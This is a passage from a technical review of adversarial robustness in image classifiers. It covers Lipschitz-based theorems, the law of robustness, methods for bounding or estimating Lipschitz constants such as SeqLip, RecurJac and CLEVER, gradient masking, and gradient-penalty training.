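- If x belongs to class A, then $D_A(x) = 0$, because x is itself a member. Members of other classes are at least 2r away, so every other $D_i(x)$ is at least 2.

If an attacker moves x by less than r, $D_A$ stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the label stays A. In l∞, the certified-radius formula gives the same radius r, with a margin of 2, L = 1/r and a factor of 2 in the denominator.

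If the classes are the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, then r = 0.5 and the boundary is at 1.5, as far from the data as possible. The boundary may have any shape as long as the gap remains. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two interlocking spirals.

Their theorem claims the Lipschitz bound only within r of the data. UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, a blog post about the same work, describes a global bound as too strict. But the first fact above holds for any two inputs, so this particular score function meets a global bound too. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, give a version for two classes A and B that is explicitly global:

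$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x,B)-\text{dist}(x,A)}{\text{dist}(x,A)+\text{dist}(x,B)}.$$

It is 1 on A, −1 on B, and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r everywhere.

Nobody can compute these functions for photographs, because they require the distance to every possible picture of a cat, including pictures nobody has taken. Using the distance to the training images instead gives the nearest-neighbour classifier, which can misclassify a new cat picture that is closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat.

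For the two concentric spheres that Gilmer and colleagues studied, r is 0.15, so the construction gives a perfect classifier with L = 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

### How far apart real images are

Yang and colleagues measured the l∞ distance between differently labelled images in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet classes).

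| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

If the images represent their classes well, the theorem guarantees stability within the radius in the last column. That radius exceeds the usual attack radius in every row. Yang and colleagues describe the attack radii as much smaller than r. This description fits Restricted ImageNet, where r is 18 times the attack radius, better than SVHN, where it is 1.5 times.

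These figures leave out a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training examples in SVHN, including a picture that appeared twice with different labels. They also removed three such pairs and two very noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. No classifier can label both copies correctly if their labels differ.

A distance of 0.212 in l∞ means that at least one colour value differs by 54 brightness levels. The usual attack may change every value, but by at most 8 levels. The measurement is much less informative about l2, because two images that differ in a single value could be only 0.212 apart in that norm too.

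The theorem applies to whole classes, but the distances were measured only between samples from them. The smallest distance between images in any finite set of distinct images is nonzero, and adding images can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. Yang and colleagues compared the real labels with random ones and found that the real classes were farther apart, so the gap is not just a result of having few images in many dimensions. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was within 0.22 of a training image from another class. This gives a rough limit, with 95% confidence, of about 0.03% on the share of new images from the same source that are that close to one. But a new image could still be close to a possible image from another class that is in neither the training set nor the test set.

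Ordinary networks can represent a robust classifier for the images in these datasets. Yang and colleagues showed this by training networks with access to the test images. Accuracy under attack was 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. These figures are empirical and don't measure accuracy on new images. Without access to the test images, the best CIFAR-10 network in the same paper reached about 52% accuracy under attack.

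Tsipras and colleagues had earlier described data on which accuracy and robustness conflict. One feature is the label itself, occasionally flipped, and each of the others follows a normal distribution with mean r for one class and −r for the other. Yang and colleagues reply that these classes overlap, because normal distributions extend over all values, and that the conflict arises only when the attacker can change every feature by at least 2r, enough to swap the two means.

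### Categories without a gap

The theorem doesn't cover categories that touch. The reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* who doubted that profitable business plans have a smooth boundary later compared them to the fractal produced by Newton's method, which finds a root of a polynomial by repeatedly improving a guess. When there are several roots, the starting points that lead to each one can form regions with infinitely intricate edges, and near an edge a tiny change in the starting point can lead to a different root. The reader thought that such edges don't matter for most business plans, but that an adversary can look for the plans where they do.

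Another participant replied that a boundary can exist and be learnable without being smooth. Some function maps business plans to profits. The worry is that a network's approximation of that function is accurate on ordinary plans but wrong on plans designed to fool it, which would be a limitation of the network.

The reply is right that the boundary need not be smooth, since the distance construction works for any shape with a gap. If plans lie right up to a fractal boundary, though, there is no gap, and no classifier can be both correct and stable at every one of them. But if a tiny change really makes a plan unprofitable, the label should change. Under the definition that Diochnos and colleagues recommend, the changed plan is then not an adversarial example.

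How much robustness is lost depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary. Suppose 2% of inputs are within 2r of another class. If we leave them out and apply the construction to the rest, the resulting classifier is correct and stable within r on the remaining 98%. The measurements suggest that the share of inputs near another class is small for the four image datasets, but nobody in the exchange gave a figure for business plans. Yang and colleagues caution that curated benchmarks can create a false sense of security, and mention self-driving cars and identifying criminal activity as more complicated tasks.

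The reader also proposed using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to blend the prompts "a horse", "a salad bowl" and "a mountain" in varying proportions with the random noise fixed, then classifying the resulting pictures. This could show how jagged the regions are for one generator and one classifier, but not whether there is a gap between photographs of horses and photographs of mountains.

### The law of robustness

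Even if a smooth function fits the training data, a network may need many parameters to represent it. Fitting n labels means solving n equations, and about n parameters are usually enough for that. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input dimensions.

Their theorem concerns n random training inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, with labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. For example, suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and a random 10% of them are wrong. The best prediction is then +0.8 or −0.8, and σ² = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A function whose mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε has fitted part of the noise. With high probability, every such function in a class with p parameters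 satisfies

$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol ≳ leaves out a constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes three things:

- The parameters are not astronomically large, and small changes in them change the function only slightly.
- The inputs come from a distribution with isoperimetry, or from a mixture of a limited number of such distributions. Here this means that a function with Lipschitz constant L is within a few multiples of L/√d of its average at almost every input.
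- The labels contain noise, so σ² is positive.

Allowing mixtures matters for data with a gap, because two common classes that are far apart cannot form one isoperimetric distribution, although each can be isoperimetric on its own.

To see why the law holds, suppose a function f with Lipschitz constant L is chosen before seeing the data, and each label is set to +1 or −1 by a coin flip. The average of f is at least 1 away from one of these two values. To fit a label with that value, f must be at least 1 away from its average, which by isoperimetry has probability about $e^{-d/L^2}$. About half of the n inputs have that label, so f fits them all with probability about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. The probability that at least one of N such functions fits is therefore at most about $N e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with p parameters can be closely approximated by a finite list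 of functions, and the logarithm of the list's length is about p, up to logarithmic factors. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 colour values. For a network with p = 10 million parameters, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000 \times 3{,}072}{10{,}000{,}000}} = \sqrt{15.36} \approx 3.9.$$

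The result is 55 with 50,000 parameters and 1 with about 154 million. Rescaling the scores doesn't avoid the law, because the function has to match labels of a fixed size.

The figure of 3.9 leaves out the factor ε/σ, the logarithms and the constant. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants that multiplies the square root by ε/512. Since ε is at most 1, the proved lower bound on L for this network is less than 0.008. This bound is too low to be useful, because any function that equals 1 at one input of length 1 and −1 at another must have L ≥ 1. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true bound may be much higher.

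A classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 3.9 could still be very robust. An input with a score of 1 would have a certified radius of 1/3.9, or 0.26, about a quarter of the image's length. For comparison, changing every value of a mid-grey image by 8 levels moves it by 6% of its length. The law therefore doesn't explain why a network of this size would be vulnerable to the usual attacks.

Bubeck and Sellke show that the law is nearly the best possible. For random inputs on a sphere, one can place a smooth bump of height $y_i$ at each training input $x_i$ and add up the bumps. The sum fits every label with a bounded Lipschitz constant because the inputs are far enough apart. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10.

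The noise assumption is essential to the law. If all labels are correct, the linear classifier of bright and dark pictures fits any number of them with L = 1 and no more parameters than there are pixels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before the network fits the noise also avoids the law. Compressing a large robust network into a small one does not avoid it unless the large network is exponentially large.

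Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with real networks, a comparison they call "highly speculative". They replace the number of pixels with an effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law would require roughly 1 to 10 million parameters on MNIST. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time.

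The ImageNet estimate depends heavily on the assumed dimension. Bubeck and Sellke mention a study that puts it at about 40. With 14 million images, nd would then be 560 million, a parameter count that networks had already reached. They point out that 40 may be too low, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Until someone settles the dimension, we can't use the law to determine whether existing networks are too small.

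### Enough parameters are not enough

The law gives a necessary condition for smoothness, but a network with more than nd parameters may still have a large Lipschitz constant. Vardi and colleagues' theorem on fragile networks holds for any width. Peter also cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. The first, in which training adjusts only the last layer, remains sensitive however many parameters it has. The second, an approximation to very wide networks, becomes robust at about nd parameters if its activation function is symmetric around zero.

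Later theorems relax the assumptions of the law:

- **Weights of any size.** An earlier conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj concerned networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed data and no limit on the weights. Peter reports a proof from July 2026 that holds up to one logarithmic factor and covers ReLU networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) is about this case. With three layers, Bubeck and Sellke had shown that some limit on the weights is necessary.
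- **No isoperimetry.** *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers any distribution on a bounded region, but its limits are weaker. They are proportional to $n^{1/d}$ or, with bounded weights, to √(n/p). In the CIFAR-10 example these are 1.004 and 0.07, so almost all of the force of the original law comes from isoperimetry.
- **Other training objectives.** *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension by Das and colleagues from squared error to a broad family of objectives that includes common ones for classification.
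- **Several scores and dependent data.** Peter extends the law to functions with K outputs, at the cost of a factor of √K in the usual l2 Lipschitz constant, and to training inputs that form a Markov chain, where each input depends on the one before. He also allows distributions that concentrate less tightly than isoperimetry requires, and mixtures whose components differ in how tightly they concentrate.

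*The Price of Robustness* (2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with the distance to the decision boundary, which is more relevant to classifiers. According to Peter's summary, a classifier that fits all n labels has an average distance of at most about p/(n√d). Here p is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class, and is at least n. For the CIFAR-10 example with p = 10 million, the bound is 3.6, ignoring constants. This is more than the diameter of a sphere of radius 1, so the bound doesn't limit the distance in this example either.

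### When a fragile rule is simpler than a robust one

A robust classifier may also be unattainable because a fragile one fits the same data with a much smaller network. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) construct an example in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*. The true label depends only on the first coordinate, a number between 0 and 1, and alternates in stripes with edges at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The second coordinate also reveals the label, because it is a tiny number δ for inputs with one label and 0 for the others.

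A small network can divide the second coordinate by δ and label every training and test input correctly. But changing that coordinate by δ makes the network misclassify the input, even though the true label stays the same. A robust network has to use the first coordinate and switch its output at every stripe. Along a straight line, the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 101 straight pieces, so it cannot switch at each of 1,000 stripes. Larger datasets contain more stripes and need more neurons. For any fixed network design and enough data, every network of that design is therefore inaccurate or unstable on some of the data, although a larger network can be both accurate and stable.

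Bastounis and colleagues conclude that standard deep learning can't remedy this instability, even with adversarial training, because people fix the size of the network before training it. This is true for their stripes, but the stripes differ greatly from photographs. Among the first 1,000 stripes, the proof guarantees stability only against changes of up to about 0.00000006, whereas one brightness level is 0.004. Even the robust network is therefore guaranteed to be stable only against changes far too small to store in an ordinary image file. The theorem covers uncountably many labelling rules, but the ones in its proof are all stripe patterns with edges in different places.

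The robust network in this theorem is also larger than the networks it is compared with. Vardi and colleagues' result comes closer to showing a failure of training, because their robust network can have the same width as the fragile one that gradient flow finds.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, for some training sets, a network that minimises the training objective exists, but no algorithm can reliably compute its outputs on the training data, even approximately. The theorem covers algorithms that can read each input to any finite precision but never exactly. Digital images consist of whole-number brightness levels that a computer reads exactly, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to training on image files.

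### Robustness on new inputs

Li and colleagues construct a ReLU network that stays accurate under attack on N training inputs of dimension d, provided there is a gap between the classes. It has about Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that, for some problems, staying accurate under attack on new inputs requires a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes.

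Their example again contains a fragile shortcut. The first d − 1 coordinates of each input lie on a grid with five positions per coordinate, spaced 0.2 apart. Each grid point has an arbitrary label, + or −. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for + and slightly below it for −, so a linear classifier that uses only this coordinate is always right. Inputs with different labels are at least 0.2 apart, so the distance construction gives a robust classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 10.

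An attacker can erase the tiny offset in the last coordinate, so a robust classifier has to store the label of almost every grid point. The labels are arbitrary, so no rule can shorten the list. There are 9.8 million labels when d = 11 and about $10^{2146}$ when d = 3,072. The score function is smooth, but no network of feasible size can represent it.

Li and colleagues conjecture that limits of this kind, rather than poor training algorithms, explain why robust accuracy falls on new images. The theorem doesn't establish this for photographs, because it shows only that some labelling of the grid is hard. Li and colleagues also prove that some classes with a gap need exponentially large networks even without an attacker. Networks of ordinary size classify photographs accurately, so photographs must be easier than this worst case, at least when there is no attacker. If the data lie on a curved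 surface of k dimensions within the input space, the required network size grows exponentially with k instead of d, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. They cite an estimate that k is about 10 for MNIST.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) suggests that if robust features are harder to fit than simple shortcut features, a network that minimises its training error will fit only the simple ones.

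Robustness can also require more training data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* describes an earlier result about two overlapping, normally distributed classes. Learning to resist l∞ attacks on them takes about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, or about 55 times as many for d = 3,072. Separating the classes doesn't remove the difficulty. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves lower bounds for robust learning on classes that a linear classifier can separate with a margin, where the number of examples needed for ordinary learning doesn't depend on d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and emphasises the amount of training data.

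## Measurements of how smooth trained networks are

Researchers have to measure how smooth a given trained network is, because none of these theorems determines it. They use the network's Jacobian, the table of slopes that describes how fast each score changes with each input value. For most networks, the Lipschitz constant L is the largest stretch that the Jacobian produces at any input. Backpropagation computes the Jacobian at one photograph quickly, but nobody can check every possible input, so researchers prove an upper bound on L, search for steep places to get a lower bound, or extrapolate from a sample. An extrapolated value may be too high or too low.

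### Multiplying the layers

Szegedy and colleagues bounded AlexNet's Lipschitz constant one layer at a time. A typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. Multiplying by W stretches a change in the input by at most the spectral norm of W, and adding b doesn't affect the difference between two outputs. Replacing negative values with zero never moves two outputs farther apart, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most 6. The product of the layer bounds is therefore an upper bound for the whole network.

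| AlexNet layer | Upper bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

The first two columns come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the third comes from multiplying them out. The table omits AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, which have their own Lipschitz constants. With L = 792,792, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.000009. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing a single value by one brightness level moves the image by 0.004, so the certificate is useless. But a large bound doesn't prove that a network is fragile, as Szegedy and colleagues point out.

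Bounds of this kind vary widely between networks. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) obtained a product of 36.2 million for AlexNet with a different set of trained weights, about 46 times the earlier figure. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives 2,510 for AlexNet and 9.67 trillion for the deeper GoogleNet, both only up to the last convolutional layer.

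### Why the product is too large

Multiplying the layer bounds assumes that the change each layer stretches most is also the change the next layer stretches most. A network with two inputs shows how wrong this can be. Suppose the first layer multiplies $x_1$ by 10 and $x_2$ by 0.1 and then sets negative values to zero. The second layer multiplies the first result by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. But the network as a whole computes

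$$(\max(0,x_1),\ \max(0,x_2)),$$

which has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The product of the spectral norms also doesn't account for neurons that are never active together. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1, the second has weights 1 and 1, and each layer has a spectral norm of √2. The product is 2, but the absolute value has L = 1 because only one of the neurons is active at any nonzero input.

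No choice of weights in a network with one hidden ReLU layer avoids this. The slope of 1 far to the right comes from neurons with positive input weights, and the slope of −1 far to the left comes from those with negative input weights. The product of the weight norms must be at least 1 for each group, and at least 2 for the two groups combined. Requiring the product to be at most 1 would therefore exclude the absolute value, even though it is 1-Lipschitz. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) discuss such limits in *Limitations of the Lipschitz Constant as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples*. They conclude that Lipschitz constants could help make networks robust, but that the methods then used to compute them had theoretical and practical shortcomings.

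Scaman and Virmaux estimated how much the mismatch between layers could matter when one layer's most amplified output direction is unrelated to the direction that the next layer amplifies most. ReLU neurons between the layers can pass on or block each component of the signal. If the layers are wide and the directions random, at most 1/π of the change, or about 32%, carries over, whichever neurons are active. Five layers have four such transitions, so the product could be too large by a factor of π⁴, or 97. This calculation assumes that each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, which real layers need not do.

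### Tighter bounds and their limits

Scaman and Virmaux turned this observation into a method called SeqLip. It splits the network at its activation layers, looks for the pattern of active neurons that lets the most change through each layer, and multiplies the results. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million patterns, few enough to try them all. For wider layers they used a gradient search, which can miss the worst pattern, so the result is only an approximate upper bound.

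They compared the methods on two groups of networks. The first had two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, and was trained to fit a random smooth function. With only two inputs, a grid search over the whole input region approximates the true L well. The second group was convolutional networks for MNIST digits. A grid search is impossible in 784 dimensions, so they looked for steep places with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

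| Network | Product of layer norms | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 4 layers | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| Two inputs, 5 layers | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| Two inputs, 7 layers | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| Two inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 107.8 |

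For the two-input networks, going from four layers to ten raised the steepest slope by a factor of 2.6 and the product by a factor of 583, so almost all of the product's growth came from the method rather than the network. For the ten-layer MNIST network, L is between 108 and about 820,000. The lower figure is probably too low, because on the ten-layer network with two inputs, simulated annealing found a slope of only 5.8, while the grid search found 17.1.

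On AlexNet, SeqLip reduced the bound from 36.2 million to 5.45 million. Scaman and Virmaux suspected that the true value was far below the product, but could not check.

They also proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard, even for a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. No algorithm can do it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For any one pattern of active neurons, the network is linear and its slope is easy to compute, but 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. The proof constructs weights for which finding the steepest pattern solves a known hard problem, maximising a quadratic function over a cube. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so L may still be easy to compute for some networks.

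### Bounds around a single image

A network may be very steep in places that no photograph comes near. To certify one photograph, it is enough to bound the local Lipschitz constant around it. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, developed a method for doing this, which has three steps:

- Choose a radius and calculate the range of values that each neuron's input can take within that distance of the image. A ReLU neuron whose input stays positive always has slope 1, and one whose input stays negative always has slope 0. Only neurons whose input might cross zero remain uncertain.
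- Work backwards from the scores, calculating the lowest and highest value that each entry of the Jacobian can have.
- Wherever the sign of an entry is certain, the worst slope for the uncertain neuron that feeds into it is certain too. Fix that slope and merge the two layers of weights on either side. This leaves a shallower network, to which the method applies again.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on networks with 5 to 10 layers, using one randomly chosen image from each dataset. For small radii, their local bounds were up to about 100 times smaller than those from Fast-Lip, an earlier method for ReLU networks. As they increased the radius, the bounds rose and then levelled off at a bound that holds for all inputs. Even this global bound was orders of magnitude below the product of the layer norms.

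They also used the fact that slopes are often smaller close to the image than farther away. Suppose the local constant is 1 within a distance of 0.5 and 3 within a distance of 1. Using 3 for the whole path limits the change in the score at distance 1 to 3 × 1, or 3. Using the smaller constant for the first half of the path gives a tighter limit of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3, or 2.

With this improvement, the bounds give radii within which the runner-up class provably cannot overtake the predicted class. For an ordinary three-layer MNIST network, the average radius over 100 images was 0.023 in l∞, or about 6 brightness levels per pixel. For a network of the same design trained on attacked images, it was 0.116, or about 30 levels. So the bounds do distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones.

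Certified radii are a poor way to compare networks of different depths, though. The four-layer network trained on attacked images had a certified radius of only 0.074. It might be less robust than the three-layer one, or the extra layer might just make the bound looser. Fast-Lip certified 0.042 for the same four-layer network, so a certified radius depends heavily on the method.

Newer network designs make bounding L harder. Many networks contain modules with a skip connection, which add their input x to a computed value φ(x). The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues bounds the Lipschitz constant of such a module by 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of φ. If φ(x) = −x/2, the module outputs x/2, so its true constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. For 27 of these modules in a row, the bound is about 57,000, while the true constant is less than a hundred-millionth.

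Attention layers, the central component of today's language models, have no finite global Lipschitz constant. The input determines the weights that the layer applies to that same input, so the layer's slope keeps growing as the input grows, like the slope of x². Luo and colleagues describe several local bounds. One, by Castin and colleagues, grows for long inputs with the square root of the number of tokens (the pieces of text or image that the layer compares), so an input 100 times as long has a bound about 10 times as large. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

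### Estimating the constant from sampled gradients

Provable bounds were very loose for large networks, so Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimated the local Lipschitz constant instead. Their score, CLEVER, divides the predicted class's lead over a rival class by an estimate of the steepest slope of that lead near the image. The result is meant to approximate a radius within which no change to the image can switch the prediction to the rival class.

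To estimate the steepest slope, they picked 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 of the image, computed the gradient at each and kept the largest. They repeated this 500 times. If the gradient's steepness has a limit, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) suggests that the 500 results should follow a distribution with a definite upper end. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the results and took its upper end as the local Lipschitz constant. This requires 512,000 gradients per image and rival class, which is feasible even for networks that classify ImageNet photographs.

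They compared the scores with an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The true safe radius is at most the distance at which an attack succeeds, because the nearest adversarial example is at that distance or closer. The table gives averages over 100 ImageNet photographs, in l2, with a randomly chosen rival class.

| Network | CLEVER score | Distance needed by the attack | Images where the score exceeded that distance |
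|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |

On average, the scores were below the attack distances and of a similar size, which makes them far more informative than a bound in the millions. But for 23% of the photographs, the score for Inception-v3 was larger than the distance to a known adversarial example, so the supposedly safe region contained that example. The share was 25% when the rival was the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Weng and colleagues note that the scores exceeded the distances by a fairly small amount in these cases.

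An older estimate, which uses the slopes between pairs of random points instead of gradients, did much worse. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it gave an average safe radius of 2.5, but the attack needed a change of only 0.37.

Weng and colleagues tested their method statistically and found that the reverse Weibull curve was compatible with the sampled maxima for nearly every image. But a good fit doesn't show that the samples reached the steepest region. In 150,528 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface. If the samples are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around the photograph, practically all of them are more than 4.99 away from it, whereas the attack found adversarial examples about 0.6 away. The samples could therefore miss a small steep region close to the photograph.

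### Gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows that CLEVER can fail completely. He takes an ordinary, fragile network and rounds every input value to one of 255 levels before the network receives it. Rounding moves each value by at most one level, so it barely protects the network. But it makes the network's output a step function of the input, with zero gradient everywhere except at the jumps. Random points almost never fall exactly on a jump, so the sampled gradients are all zero and the network gets an extremely high CLEVER score.

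CLEVER applies only to functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a staircase has none. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp, which gives the function a finite but enormous Lipschitz constant. If the ramps take up one part in 10¹³ of each step, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the 150,528 colour values in any of 512,000 samples lands on a ramp, so the sampled gradients are still almost certain to be zero.

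Gradient masking means making a network's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. It can happen by accident, because a sigmoid neuron with a very large input has a slope so close to zero that a computer may round it to zero. Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His main objection is that CLEVER gives no warning when gradient masking occurs, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

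His staircase is artificial and does not prove that gradient masking distorted any of the published scores, but one of Weng and colleagues' own results gives some reason to suspect it. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken, raised the average CLEVER score of their convolutional MNIST network by 20%, from 0.721 to 0.865. The distance the attack needed rose by only 3%, from 1.500 to 1.548. On CIFAR-10, the score rose by 81% and the attack distance by 46%. The comparison is not conclusive, because the attack may also have missed closer adversarial examples.

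The same ramps show that even an enormous L, known exactly, doesn't prove that a classifier is fragile. Suppose we put them in front of the linear classifier that separates bright pictures from dark ones. The combined classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 10¹³, up from 1, because all the ramps can be steep at once. But an attacker has to move a typical bright picture by at least 97 to change its label. Each ramp is very steep but raises its value by only one brightness level, which is too little to change the label of such a picture.

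With the ramps in place, a valid upper bound would therefore be at least 10¹³ and would certify almost nothing, even for a robust classifier. Sampled gradients would have the opposite problem, suggesting complete safety even for a fragile classifier.

### Scores along adversarial directions

An actual adversarial example is more direct evidence than either kind of measurement, because it also gives a lower bound on L. If a change of length |δ| reduces a margin m to zero, then L is at least m/(√2|δ|). For example, if a margin of 10 disappears within a distance of 0.1, L must be at least about 71, and this large value can't be the result of a loose estimate.

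Brau and colleagues illustrate this kind of collapse by plotting the margin around an image for two classifiers at the same scale. One is an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network, and the other has a known small Lipschitz constant. They note that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin at the image and still lose it within a much shorter distance.

Plots like this show how steep the score is near one image. They don't show whether the adversarial example is in a tiny irregular pocket, as Szegedy and colleagues first imagined, or whether the score declines steadily and stays low. One of Szegedy and colleagues' experiments favours a steady decline. They distorted MNIST test digits until a small network misclassified all of them, with an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel. They then increased each distortion to 0.1 without changing its direction, and the network still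 misclassified every digit. If the adversarial examples had been in tiny pockets, many of the larger distortions should have gone past them, and the network should have classified those digits correctly again.

The longer distortions also caused more errors on other networks. For a network trained on a separate half of the MNIST training images, the error rate rose from 5.9% to 43%, while random noise of size 0.1 caused errors on less than 3% of the digits. The direction's effect is therefore not entirely specific to one network.

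In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) moved images along particular directions in input space and recorded the class scores that convolutional image classifiers gave them. The scores followed regular curves over long ranges, and individual directions tended to be associated with particular classes. The networks were most vulnerable along the same directions they relied on to classify images correctly. On this account, an adversarial change exploits the same sensitivity that makes the network accurate, so removing that sensitivity reduces accuracy unless the network learns to use other directions.

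A score can be regular along the lines tested and still be irregular elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues used their Jacobian bounds to calculate a distance from an image of the digit 1 within which the gradient of that digit's score cannot be zero. For a two-layer network, they proved that the gradient cannot be zero at any distance. The guaranteed distance shrank as they added layers, up to ten. Deeper networks may have more irregular scores, but the bounds also loosen with depth, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

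## Experiments that train networks to be smoother

Measurements on trained networks show that steep scores and adversarial examples occur together, but not that steepness causes the vulnerability. To test this, researchers train networks of the same design with and without a penalty on some kind of roughness, then attack both.

Most of these experiments use the attack projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes repeated gradient steps that increase the loss ℓ(x), which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. After each step, it moves the image back inside the permitted radius. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to it. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, classified 94.9% of CIFAR-10 test images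 correctly, but 0.0% when 20 steps of PGD could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels.

Robust accuracy measured this way is empirical and can only overestimate the true figure, because a better attack might fool the network on more images.

### Penalties on the gradient

The most direct penalty adds a multiple of $|\nabla \ell(x)|^2$ to the training objective, so that small changes to a training image have little effect on the loss. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, penalise the gradients of the differences between scores instead. For n training images and K classes, their cross-Lipschitz penalty is

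$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\;\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{a,b}\,\bigl|\nabla (F_a-F_b)(x_i)\bigr|^2,$$

the average squared slope of the score differences, taken over all training images and all pairs of classes a and b.

The label depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same function to every score changes neither the label nor this penalty, but it could greatly change a penalty on each score's own gradient.

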